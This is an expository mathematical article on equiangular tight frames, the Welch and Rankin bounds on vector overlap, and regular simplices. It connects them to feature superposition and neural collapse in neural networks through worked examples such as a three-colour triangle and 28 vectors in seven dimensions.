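# Equiangular tight frames, the Welch bound and the simplex geometry of neural collapse

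## Vectors, overlaps and the two settings

At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular. In any larger set, some directions must overlap, which raises the questions of how small the overlaps can be and which arrangements make them smallest. The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest overlap among n unit vectors in d dimensions. The sets of vectors that reach it are called equiangular tight frames, or ETFs. Every pair of vectors in an ETF overlaps by the same amount, and together the vectors cover all directions of the space evenly. ETFs are part of frame theory, which studies sets of vectors that span a space with some redundancy and has long had uses in coding, denoising and compressed sensing. Since 2020, researchers have also found ETFs, or arrangements close to them, inside neural networks, in two settings that look rather different.

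### Inner products and two matrices

The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates. For vectors of length one it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The inner product with a unit vector u also measures how much of u a vector h contains. If h = 3u, then ⟨u, h⟩ = 3. Adding a vector perpendicular to u to h leaves this value unchanged, but adding one that is not perpendicular changes it, and most of what follows comes from that.

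The unit vectors w₁, …, wₙ form the columns of a d-by-n matrix W. The *Gram matrix* WᵀW is n-by-n and has ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ in row i and column j, so its diagonal entries are 1 and its other entries are the overlaps. The *frame operator* WWᵀ is d-by-d and is the sum of the n matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ. For any unit vector v, vᵀWWᵀv is the sum of the squares ⟨wᵢ, v⟩², so it measures how heavily the set covers the direction v.

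The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. (If WᵀWx = λx, multiplying both sides by W gives WWᵀ(Wx) = λ(Wx).) Rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the Gram matrix, but it can change the frame operator. Renumbering the vectors reorders the Gram matrix's rows and columns but doesn't change the frame operator. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer the frame operator for finding structure in a weight matrix whose columns are in no useful order.

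When n is greater than d, some off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix must be nonzero, so at least two of the vectors overlap. If all n vectors were perpendicular, the Gram matrix would be the n-by-n identity, which has n nonzero eigenvalues. But the Gram matrix shares its nonzero eigenvalues with the frame operator, which has at most d.

A set of vectors is a *tight frame* if its frame operator is a multiple A of the identity, which means it covers every direction equally. For unit vectors, A must equal n/d, because the Gram matrix and the frame operator have the same nonzero eigenvalues and so their traces, n and dA, are equal. *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (Morgenshtern and Bölcskei, 2011) includes an example that is not tight, consisting of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) in the plane. Its frame operator has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the set covers the direction of (1, −1) three times as heavily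 as the direction of (1, 1).

### Three features in a plane

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a vector h. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in this space. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give as examples that a text is in French or that it mentions a dog. If feature i has strength xᵢ and direction wᵢ, the activation vector is the weighted sum

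h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ = Wx.

The idea that features are directions is a substantial assumption. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) defend it in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but they could not settle on a definition of "feature" and offered three working definitions instead. Later work has also found features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction.

*Superposition* means representing more features than there are dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so reading out one feature also picks up part of any other active feature that overlaps with it. This false signal is called *interference*. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition of superposition, which also requires that a decoder of a stated kind can recover each feature to within a stated error. The broader definition is enough here, but it doesn't cover recovering the features'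 values, which is harder than fitting their directions into the space.

The smallest example with any real geometry in it has three features in two dimensions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, present it with colours. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). The three vectors have length one and stand at 120 degrees to each other, like the spokes of the Mercedes-Benz star. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so the Gram matrix is:

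| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **red** | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| **green** | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| **blue** | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

The Gram matrix has eigenvalues 3/2, 3/2 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, 1, 1), because the three vectors sum to zero. The frame operator is 3/2 times the 2-by-2 identity, which matches n/d = 3/2, so the set is tight. Since its overlaps also all have the same size, it is an ETF.

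To read the features out of h, take the inner product of h with each of the three directions, which amounts to computing WᵀWx. Then apply the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Apart from an adjustable constant, this is the readout that Elhage and colleagues use in their toy models. Four inputs show how it behaves:

| Strengths (red, green, blue) | Inner products | After ReLU |
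|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| (1, 0.3, 0) | (0.85, −0.2, −0.65) | (0.85, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With red alone, the interference on green and blue is negative, so ReLU removes it and the readout is perfect. With red and green at full strength, each lowers the other's reading by 1/2, so the readout still identifies the right two features, but at half their values. Doubling the output would correct this, but it would also double the already correct reading for a single active feature. In the third row, green's reading is 0.3 − 1/2, which is below zero, so ReLU removes it. In general, the weaker of two active features vanishes whenever it has no more than half the strength of the stronger. With all three equally active, the activation vector is zero, so no readout can distinguish the input from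 an empty one.

The third and fourth rows fail for different reasons. In the third row, the activation vector h, about (0.85, 0.26), still contains the answer. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and if at most two features are active, the sector containing h shows which two they could be. Two equations in two unknowns then give their strengths exactly, so a better decoder could recover what the simple readout loses. In the fourth row, three features are active and the encoding itself loses information. In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point of the plane.

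Superposition therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning that few features are active at a time. Suppose each of the three colours is active independently in 5% of inputs. Then exactly one is active in about 13.5% of inputs, and two or more in about 0.7%. Interference between active features distorts roughly one in twenty of the inputs that contain any colour, but the plane can represent a third feature in exchange.

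The sign of the overlaps matters too. Reversing the blue vector to (1/2, √3/2) leaves the frame operator unchanged, since it contains only the products wᵢwᵢᵀ. The overlaps still all have size 1/2, so the new set is also an ETF, but blue now overlaps with red and green by +1/2. When red alone is active, the inner products are (1, −1/2, 1/2), and the ReLU outputs 1/2 for blue even though blue is inactive. Subtracting 1/2 from every inner product before the ReLU removes this error but also shrinks the red signal to 1/2. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that, with one active feature, negative interference is harmless under a ReLU but positive interference is not. Whether "nearly orthogonal" should refer to the size of the inner product or to its signed value thus depends on how one reads the vectors out.

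Triangles and other regular simplices can also be combined by placing them in mutually orthogonal subspaces, which gives an *orthogonal sum of simplices*. Ivanov and colleagues place five features in three dimensions this way. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in the horizontal plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the vertical axis. Because the plane and the axis are perpendicular, a feature interferes only with others in its own group. The frame operator has eigenvalue 3/2 twice, for the plane, and 2 once, for the axis, so the full set is not tight, although each group is tight within its own subspace.

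A regular simplex generalizes the opposite pair, equilateral triangle and regular tetrahedron to any number of corners. It consists of n unit vectors that sum to zero and have the same inner product c for every pair. Taking the inner product of one vector with the sum gives 1 + (n−1)c = 0, so c = −1/(n−1), which is −1 for the pair, −1/2 for the triangle and −1/3 for the tetrahedron. The n vectors span n − 1 dimensions, so the simplex fits into d dimensions only if n is at most d + 1. It is usually called a *simplex ETF* in this literature.

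### Classifiers

The other setting is a network that sorts inputs into n classes, for instance photographs into "cat", "dog" and "truck". Such a network consists of many layers that turn the input into a vector h of d numbers, the *last-layer activations*, followed by one simple final step. For each class c the final step has an output weight vector w_c and a number b_c, the bias, and computes a score, or logit,

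z_c = ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c.

The network's answer is the class with the highest score. (Papers on classifiers often call the whole vector h "the features". In the sense used here a feature is one direction, and h is an activation vector.)

For training, the scores have to become probabilities. The *softmax* function does this by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)).

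The *cross-entropy* loss for one example is −log p_c, where p_c is the probability the network gives to the correct class c. The loss would be zero if p_c were 1, and it grows without limit as p_c approaches zero. Training adjusts the output weights and all earlier layers to reduce the average loss over the training examples.

The triangle shows how the two functions behave. Suppose three classes have the three vectors at 120 degrees as their output weights, with no biases, and an example of the first class has the activation h = s·w₁. Its scores are s, −s/2 and −s/2, and softmax gives the correct class the probability 1/(1 + 2exp(−3s/2)). At s = 1 this is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. At s = 4 it is 0.995 and the loss is 0.005. The answer is correct at any positive s, but the loss keeps falling as s grows and never reaches zero. Training can therefore keep rearranging a network's activations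 long after the network has stopped making mistakes on the training examples.

The *class mean* μ_c is the average last-layer activation over the training examples of class c. The centred class mean is μ_c minus the global mean, which is the average activation over all training examples. If every class has the same number of examples, the centred class means add up to zero, as the three colour vectors do.

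A classifier can have many classes. A language model that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, is formally a classifier with one class for every token in its vocabulary. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* that giving such a model as many dimensions as classes is usually infeasible. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* that nearly all research on the geometry of class means still covers only the case n ≤ d + 1, where a regular simplex fits.

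### Where the two settings meet

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the centred class means of image classifiers approach the corners of a regular simplex late in training. This is one part of a pattern they named neural collapse. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to represent many sparse features in few dimensions, and the features ended up at the corners of regular figures, including triangles and tetrahedra.

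Geometry alone determines how close to orthogonal n vectors in d dimensions can be. It is less clear why simplices arise both in a classifier, where exactly one class is correct at a time, and in a toy model, where several features may be active together. The two might share a cause, or the simplex might simply be the solution to many different problems when the number of vectors is small enough. Even if both kinds of training do lead to a simplex, it may not be an optimal way to represent information. The colour triangle's readout is perfect when one feature is active but returns nothing when three are equally active.

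## The Welch and Rankin bounds on overlap

Reversing one vector of the colour triangle leaves the size of every overlap unchanged but makes the ReLU readout worse, so nearness to orthogonality needs two measures. The *coherence* of a set of unit vectors is the largest absolute value |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| over all pairs of different vectors. The largest *signed overlap* is the largest value of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ itself over the same pairs. Two opposite vectors have inner product −1, which gives them the worst possible coherence but the best possible signed overlap. Rankin proved a lower bound on the largest signed overlap in *The Closest Packing of Spherical Caps in n Dimensions* (1955), and Lloyd Welch proved one on the coherence in 1974. Both bounds have short proofs that use the fact that the largest number in a list is at least as large as the average.

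### The Welch bound

Datta, Howard and Cochran (2009), in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds*, derive Welch's limit from two properties of the Gram matrix G = WᵀW. Its trace is n, and it has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. These eigenvalues, λ₁, …, λ_d (padded with zeros if there are fewer than d), sum to the trace, n.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the square of a sum of d numbers is at most d times the sum of their squares. Applied to the eigenvalues, it gives

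n² = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² ≤ d(λ₁² + … + λ_d²).

For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squares of all the entries, because both are the trace of G². Hence

Σᵢⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² ≥ n²/d.

The left side is the *total squared overlap* of the set, which frame theorists call the frame potential. The diagonal entries contribute n to it whatever the vectors are. The other n(n−1) entries must therefore contribute at least n²/d − n, which is n(n−d)/d. Dividing by their number shows that the average squared overlap is at least (n−d)/(d(n−1)). The largest squared overlap is at least the average, so taking the square root gives the Welch bound:

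coherence ≥ √((n−d)/(d(n−1))).

For the colour triangle, with n = 3 and d = 2, the right side is √(1/4) = 1/2, which equals the triangle's coherence. When n equals d, the bound is zero, and perpendicular vectors reach it. When n is less than d, the number under the root is negative, so the formula gives no bound.

The bound grows little as vectors are added. In 100 dimensions it is 0.071 for 200 vectors and 0.095 for 1,000, and it approaches 1/√100 = 0.1 as the number of vectors goes to infinity. An overlap of 0.095 corresponds to an angle of about 84.6 degrees, so the bound does not rule out 1,000 directions in 100 dimensions with every pair within six degrees of perpendicular. But it is only a lower limit, and for many combinations of n and d no set of vectors reaches it.

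### Two conditions for equality

The proof contains two inequalities, and a set reaches the Welch bound only if both hold with equality.

Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality when all d eigenvalues are the same. Each must then be n/d, so the frame operator is n/d times the identity and the set is a tight frame. Among sets of n unit vectors in d dimensions, tight frames have the smallest total squared overlap.

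The step from the average to the largest squared overlap holds with equality when all pairs have the same absolute inner product. A tight frame that also meets this condition is an equiangular tight frame (ETF), and only ETFs reach the Welch bound. In signal design, Datta and colleagues follow a convention in which a "Welch bound equality set" is one that reaches the minimum total squared overlap, so it need only be a tight frame. Under this convention, an ETF is a "maximal" Welch bound equality set.

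A calculation by Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017), in *Equiangular tight frames that contain regular simplices*, shows exactly how the total depends on tightness. If ‖·‖² stands for the sum of a matrix's squared entries, then

‖WWᵀ − (n/d)I‖² = Σᵢⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² − n²/d.

The left side measures how far the frame operator is from that of a tight frame, and the right side is the amount by which the total squared overlap exceeds its minimum. The earlier example of a set that isn't tight used the plane vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). If we shorten the third to length one, the frame operator has eigenvalues 1 and 2, whereas both would be 3/2 for a tight frame. The squared differences add up to 1/2. The total squared overlap is 5, which exceeds the minimum of 9/2 by the same amount.

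Tightness alone says little about individual pairs. Consider three ways to place four unit vectors in a plane:

- at successive angles of 45 degrees, as (1, 0), (1, 1)/√2, (0, 1) and (−1, 1)/√2;
- as a cross, with two perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors;
- as (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) twice.

All three sets have the frame operator 2I and the minimum total squared overlap, 4²/2 = 8, but the first has coherence 0.71 and the other two have coherence 1. In the third set, the features in each of two pairs share a direction, so no readout could distinguish the members of a pair.

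The reason is that tightness fixes only the total interference each feature causes. In a tight frame, the squared overlaps of any vector wᵢ with the whole set, itself included, add up to wᵢᵀWWᵀwᵢ = n/d. If only feature i is active, with strength 1, the squares of the false signals on the other features add up to n/d − 1, before any ReLU. This total may fall on one other feature, as it does with the duplicated vectors, or spread over all of them, and in an ETF it spreads evenly.

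In one problem from quantum information theory, the even spread makes no difference. Farokhi and Xiao (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Principle for Optimal Quantum Encoding*, study how to encode n values in the states of a d-dimensional quantum system when n exceeds d. They rate an encoding by how much a measurement can improve the chance of guessing something about the encoded value. By this criterion every tight frame is optimal. If the n values are equally likely, the best measurement identifies the right one with probability d/n, whether the encoding uses an ETF or duplicated perpendicular vectors. For example, if four values are stored as two pairs of duplicates, a measurement identifies the pair with certainty, and a guess within the pair is right half the time. Farokhi and Xiao single out ETFs among the optimal encodings for their symmetry and small pairwise overlaps, but this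 preference doesn't follow from the guessing criterion.

Equiangular vectors that do not form a tight frame also fail to attain the Welch bound. Wei, Cobucci and Tavakoli (2024), in *Non-projective Bell state measurements*, looked for ETFs in four real dimensions because these ETFs correspond to a certain kind of measurement on two quantum bits. They found one with five vectors, whose squared overlap is 1/16, as the Welch formula gives. For six vectors the formula gives 1/10. Wei and colleagues checked the possible sign patterns of the Gram matrix, which reduce to 16 cases, and found that six equiangular vectors fit into four dimensions only if their squared overlap is at least 1/9. Their coherence is therefore at least 0.333, slightly above the Welch bound of 0.316, so no ETF of six vectors exists in four real dimensions.

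### Rankin's bound

Signed overlap calls for a sum without squares. The squared length of the vector w₁ + … + wₙ cannot be negative. Multiplied out, it consists of n diagonal terms equal to 1 and n(n−1) overlaps, so

0 ≤ ‖w₁ + … + wₙ‖² = n + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ ≤ n + n(n−1) · (largest signed overlap).

Rearranging gives Rankin's first bound, that the largest signed overlap is at least −1/(n−1). Fickus, Jasper and colleagues (2017) point out in *A brief introduction to equi-chordal and equi-isoclinic tight fusion frames* that equality requires every overlap to be −1/(n−1), so only a regular simplex reaches the bound, and it fits in d dimensions only if n is at most d + 1.

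The bound can also be stated in terms of distance, since ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2⟨u, v⟩ for unit vectors. Minimizing the largest signed overlap is therefore the same as maximizing the smallest distance between two points on the sphere. Mathematicians call this the Tammes problem, after a Dutch botanist who studied how pores are distributed on pollen grains.

A stronger limit applies to d + 2 or more vectors: at least one overlap must be zero or positive. The conditions y₁w₁ + … + yₙwₙ = 0 and y₁ + … + yₙ = 0 are d + 1 linear equations in at least d + 2 unknowns, so they have a solution in which the numbers yᵢ are not all zero. Since these numbers add up to zero, some are positive and some are negative. Moving the negative terms of the first equation to the other side gives two sums with positive weights, over separate groups of vectors, that both equal some vector v. The squared length of v is the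 inner product of the two sums, which is a positively weighted sum of overlaps between the groups. If all overlaps were negative, ‖v‖² would be negative too, which is impossible. The introduction by Fickus and colleagues has a shorter version in which both sums equal zero. Some sets have no such sums, such as four vectors that all point into the same half of the plane, but the argument here works without them.

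Up to 2d vectors can have a largest signed overlap of 0. The d coordinate directions and their opposites form such a set, called an orthoplex or cross-polytope. In three dimensions, it consists of the corners of an octahedron. Removing vectors from this set gives one with largest signed overlap 0 for every n from d + 2 to 2d. Rankin pointed out that if d + 2 points can be placed at least a given distance apart, so can 2d points. In 100 dimensions, for example, going from 102 vectors to 200 need not increase the largest signed overlap.

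Among any 2d + 1 unit vectors in d dimensions, at least two have positive overlap. Rankin proved this by reducing the dimension one step at a time. Suppose no two of the vectors had positive overlap. We can rotate the set so that one of them points to the south pole. All the others must then lie on the equator or north of it, with at most one at the north pole. We set aside any vectors at the poles and delete the vertical coordinate of the rest. This subtracts from each overlap the product of two heights, neither of which is negative, so no overlap becomes positive. Rescaling the vectors to length one doesn't change any signs. At least 2d − 1 vectors remain in d − 1 dimensions, which is again one more than twice the dimension, so we can repeat the step until we have five vectors in a plane, every two of them at least 90 degrees apart. The five angles between neighboring vectors would then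 add up to at least 450 degrees, which is impossible because the angles around a circle total 360.

*Uniquely optimal codes of low complexity are symmetric* (Cox, King and colleagues, 2020) describes all sets of n vectors, with n between d + 2 and 2d, whose largest signed overlap is 0. If two vectors are linked whenever their overlap is negative, the set splits into connected groups, and vectors in different groups are perpendicular. Within a group, the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which concerns matrices with nonnegative entries, permits at most one linear relation between the vectors. A group of m vectors therefore spans m or m − 1 dimensions, and at least n − d groups must span only m − 1 for the whole set to fit in d dimensions. Each of those groups forms a simplex around the origin, though not necessarily a regular one.

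For n = 2d, the only arrangement that satisfies these conditions, apart from rotations and reflections, is d perpendicular pairs of opposite vectors. Five vectors in three dimensions can be arranged in more than one way. For example, rock, paper and scissors can lie on the equator with heads and tails at the poles, as before. The three vectors on the equator can move along it as long as no two come closer than 90 degrees. If two of them are opposite each other and perpendicular to the third, the set is an octahedron with one corner missing. Rankin's bound does not distinguish between these arrangements, which matters for Alcala and colleagues, who use the classification to study classifiers.

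With more than 2d vectors, the largest signed overlap must be positive, and no general formula for its minimum is known. Cox and colleagues list a few sets that have been proven optimal, such as the 12 vertices of the icosahedron. No one has explicit sets that are proven, or even conjectured, to be optimal for infinitely many values of n in any fixed dimension of three or more.

### Constructing the simplex

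Regular simplices exist for every n, and one can write them down directly. Start with the n standard basis vectors e₁, …, eₙ of n-dimensional space, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. They are perpendicular to each other, but they all lean towards the all-ones vector **1** = (1, …, 1). Removing that common part from each gives

pᵢ = eᵢ − (1/n)**1**.

The squared length of pᵢ is 1 − 1/n, and the inner product of two different ones is −1/n. Multiplying every pᵢ by √(n/(n−1)) restores length one and turns the inner products into −1/(n−1). The vectors add up to zero and lie in the (n−1)-dimensional subspace perpendicular to **1**. Their Gram matrix is

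G = (n/(n−1)) · (I − J/n),

where J is the n-by-n matrix of ones. It has the eigenvalue 0 once, for **1**, and the eigenvalue n/(n−1) for every direction perpendicular to **1**. All the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so the simplex is a tight frame in its subspace.

For n = 3, the construction gives (2, −1, −1)/√6, (−1, 2, −1)/√6 and (−1, −1, 2)/√6. These vectors have three coordinates but lie in a plane. Their coordinates along the perpendicular directions (2, −1, −1)/√6 and (0, 1, −1)/√2 in that plane are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are the red, green and blue vectors of the colour triangle.

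One can also build the coordinates row by row, by finding n − 1 rows of equal norm that are perpendicular to each other and to the all-ones row. For n = 4, the rows (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) satisfy this. Their columns are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), which are four alternate corners of a cube and form a regular tetrahedron. Dividing each column by √3 gives unit vectors whose pairwise inner products all equal −1/3.

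### Where the two bounds agree and where they part

At n = d + 1, the Welch bound is √(1/d²) = 1/d and Rankin's is −1/d. The simplex reaches both. The colour triangle with its blue vector reversed reaches only the Welch bound, so the two criteria are not equivalent even here. The definition in Fickus and colleagues' paper on simplices counts such reversed versions as regular simplices, while their introduction to fusion frames requires every overlap to be negative. Under the second definition, every ETF of d + 1 real vectors is a simplex ETF, possibly with some vectors reversed.

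For other values of n the two criteria select different sets, as these arrangements in three dimensions show:

| Arrangement | n | Coherence | Welch bound | Largest signed overlap | Rankin's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three perpendicular vectors | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Triangle in a plane | 3 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Tetrahedron, one vector reversed | 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
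| Triangle and perpendicular pair | 5 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Octahedron (three opposite pairs) | 6 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| One vector along each icosahedron diagonal | 6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

When n is at most d, the n vectors can all be perpendicular, which gives coherence 0. A simplex has a worse coherence, 1/(n−1), but a better signed overlap, −1/(n−1). The difference is large for three vectors and negligible for a thousand, where the simplex's overlaps are about −0.001. In a classifier, the overlap between output weights affects the gap between scores. If an example of class c has the activation s·w_c, then, ignoring biases, its score for class c exceeds its score for another class c′ by s(1 − ⟨w_c, w_c′⟩). This gap is s for perpendicular output weights and s·n/(n−1) for a simplex.

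When n is at least d + 2, no set can reach both bounds. A set that reaches the Welch bound is an ETF, so all its overlaps have the same nonzero size, and Rankin's second bound implies that at least one of them is positive. The largest signed overlap of such an ETF therefore equals its coherence, and reversing vectors cannot lower it. The two rows for six vectors show the two options. The octahedron has no positive overlaps but has three pairs of exactly opposite vectors, whereas the icosahedron's diagonals are all moderately close to perpendicular but have some positive overlaps.

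Which arrangement is better depends on what the vectors are for. With the colour triangle's ReLU readout and one feature active at a time, only positive overlaps cause errors, so by Rankin's theorem d dimensions can hold at most 2d features without error. The octahedron therefore holds six features without error, while the icosahedron's diagonals do not. But two opposite features of the octahedron cancel if they are active together, and at equal strengths they leave h at zero, as the three colours did together. No two features along the icosahedron's diagonals can cancel this way.

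### The Welch bound as Rankin's bound for lines

The coherence ignores signs, so it depends only on the lines through the vectors. This suggests a way to get one bound from the other, which Fickus and colleagues explain in their introduction to fusion frames. Replace each vector w by the matrix wwᵀ, which is the same for w and −w. Treat these matrices as vectors of d² numbers. The inner product of wwᵀ and uuᵀ is then ⟨w, u⟩², which is never negative, because all such matrices share a common part, the identity divided by d. Subtracting this part and rescaling to length one gives points on a sphere whose signed overlap is

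(⟨w, u⟩² − 1/d) / (1 − 1/d).

Rankin's first bound implies that the largest of these is at least −1/(n−1). Solving for ⟨w, u⟩² gives (n−d)/(d(n−1)), the square of the Welch bound. An ETF therefore corresponds to a regular simplex in a larger space of matrices. John Conway, Ronald Hardin and Neil Sloane had used Rankin's result in this way to bound how far apart subspaces can be, but according to Fickus and colleagues, they seem to have overlooked that the Welch bound is a special case.

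In the plane, the construction doubles every angle. The colour triangle's vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees move to 0, 240 and 480 degrees, and since 480 degrees is the same direction as 120, they form a triangle again. The four vectors at steps of 45 degrees move to steps of 90 degrees and form a cross. Opposite vectors land on the same point, which is why they count as identical in the coherence, and perpendicular vectors land on opposite points.

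The cross shows that no four vectors in the plane have lower coherence than the four at 45-degree steps, even though their coherence of 0.71 is well above the Welch bound of 0.58. Four points on a circle are too many for a simplex, so by Rankin's second bound some pair has a signed overlap of at least 0, which means ⟨w, u⟩² is at least 1/2 for that pair. In general, the matrices lie in a space of d(d+1)/2 − 1 dimensions. When n exceeds d(d+1)/2, they cannot form a simplex, and the coherence must be at least 1/√d.

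### From sphere packing to signal design

Rankin wrote about fitting circular caps onto a sphere without overlap. He credited earlier proofs of the jump from d + 2 to 2d points to Davenport and Hajós, and in three dimensions to Schütte and van der Waerden. Welch's problem came from communications, where transmitters that share a channel each need their own signal, and any correlation between two signals lets one transmitter interfere with the other. His bound showed that many designers had been looking for signal sets that could not exist. Welch and Scholtz (1976), in *Research in Communication Theory*, reported that for many choices of dimension and number of signals, known sets already came within 1.5 decibels of the bound.

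Welch in fact proved a whole family of bounds, one for each whole number r:

coherence²ʳ ≥ (1/(n−1)) · (n/N − 1), where N = (d+r−1)! / (r!(d−1)!).

The case r = 1 is the Welch bound above. For larger r, Datta and colleagues raise every entry of the Gram matrix to the power r. The new matrix still has ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, but it may have up to N nonzero eigenvalues instead of d, and the rest of the proof carries over. These higher bounds are nontrivial only when n exceeds N, so they matter for sets with far more vectors than dimensions. For a million vectors in 100 dimensions, the first bound gives a coherence of at least 0.100, the second 0.118 and the third 0.130. The fourth is trivial because N is then about 4.4 million.

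## Which equiangular tight frames exist and how many vectors fit

For many combinations of n and d, no ETF exists, so no set of n vectors in d dimensions reaches the Welch bound. An ETF always exists when n = d (perpendicular vectors) and when n = d + 1 (the regular simplex). Datta and Oldroyd (2018) point out in *Low Coherence Unit Norm Tight Frames* that existence is not guaranteed for any larger number of vectors.

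### Gerzon's limit

At most d(d+1)/2 lines in d dimensions can be equiangular, whether or not the vectors along them form a tight frame. Lemmens and Seidel published this limit, known as Gerzon's, in 1973. The proof uses the matrices Pᵢ = wᵢwᵢᵀ, where Pᵢ projects onto the line through wᵢ. If the lines have a common overlap c < 1, two different projections have inner product c², and each has inner product 1 with itself.

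Suppose some combination a₁P₁ + … + aₙPₙ is zero, and let S be the sum of the numbers aᵢ. The inner product of the combination with Pⱼ is then also zero:

aⱼ + c²(S − aⱼ) = 0, so aⱼ(1 − c²) = −c²S.

The right side is the same for every j, so all the aⱼ equal one number a, and S = na. Substituting this gives a(1 + (n−1)c²) = 0, so a = 0 and the projections are linearly independent. Each projection is a symmetric d-by-d matrix, determined by its d(d+1)/2 entries on and above the diagonal, so there can be at most d(d+1)/2 of them.

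Radio engineers and quantum physicists often work with complex vectors. The same proof applies, with c as the absolute value of the inner product, but the matrices have d real entries on the diagonal and d(d−1)/2 complex ones above it. Each matrix is therefore specified by d² real numbers, so the complex limit is d². Neural networks ordinarily have real activations, so the smaller limit for real vectors applies to them.

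The colour triangle reaches Gerzon's limit in the plane, and the six diagonals of the icosahedron reach it in three dimensions. No set of seven vectors in three dimensions attains the Welch bound of 0.471. Datta and Oldroyd instead add the three coordinate axes to the tetrahedron built earlier from alternate corners of a cube, which gives a tight frame with coherence 1/√3, or 0.577. They prove that no tight frame of seven vectors containing the tetrahedron has lower coherence. Nor does any other set of seven vectors, because Rankin's second bound implies that the coherence of a set this large is at least 1/√d.

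### Twenty-eight vectors in seven dimensions

The 28 rearrangements of the vector (−3, −3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) form one of the few larger sets that reach the limit. There is one for each pair of positions that the two −3s can occupy. The coordinates of each vector add to zero, so all 28 lie in the seven-dimensional space perpendicular to (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

Every vector has squared length 9 + 9 + 6 = 24. If two vectors share one −3 position, their inner product is 9 − 3 − 3 + 5 = 8. If they share none, it is −12 + 4 = −8. Dividing by 24 gives overlaps of 1/3 and −1/3. The square of the Welch bound for n = 28 and d = 7 is 21/(7 · 27) = 1/9, so the set reaches the bound and is an ETF. It also reaches Gerzon's limit, which is 7 · 8/2 = 28 for d = 7.

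This ETF contains two smaller ones. The first consists of the 16 vectors with one −3 among the first four positions and the other among the last four. These vectors are also perpendicular to (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), so they lie in a six-dimensional subspace. The second consists of the 10 vectors with both −3s among the first five positions. Their last three coordinates are all equal, so they lie in a five-dimensional subspace. The Welch bound is again 1/3 in both cases.

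Fickus and Mixon (2015), in *Tables of the existence of equiangular tight frames*, survey the known constructions, which include these real examples:

| Vectors | Dimensions | Size of every overlap | Gerzon's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 1/√5 | 6 |
| 10 | 5 | 1/3 | 15 |
| 16 | 6 | 1/3 | 21 |
| 28 | 7 | 1/3 | 28 |
| 36 | 15 | 1/5 | 120 |
| 276 | 23 | 1/5 | 276 |

### Naimark complements

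Four dimensions are missing from the table, although Gerzon's limit would allow ten lines there. To see why six vectors fail, look at the rows of the matrix W instead of its columns. In a tight frame WWᵀ = (n/d)I, so the d rows are perpendicular to each other and all have squared length n/d. The rows have n coordinates, which leaves room for n − d more rows of the same length, perpendicular to each other and to the first d. Call the matrix of new rows V. Stacking W on V gives a square matrix with perpendicular rows of equal length, and the columns of such a matrix are perpendicular too. Therefore

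WᵀW + VᵀV = (n/d)I.

The columns of V are n vectors in n − d dimensions, all with squared length n/d − 1, and their inner products are the negatives of those in W. If W is an ETF, V is one too after rescaling. Frame theorists call V the *Naimark complement* of W. For example, the complement of a tetrahedron is, up to scale, the single row (1, 1, 1, 1).

No ETF of six real vectors in four dimensions exists, because its complement would be an ETF of six vectors in the plane, which holds at most three equiangular lines. Wei and colleagues reached the same conclusion by checking sign patterns. The complement argument also rules out complex vectors, since two complex dimensions hold at most four equiangular lines.

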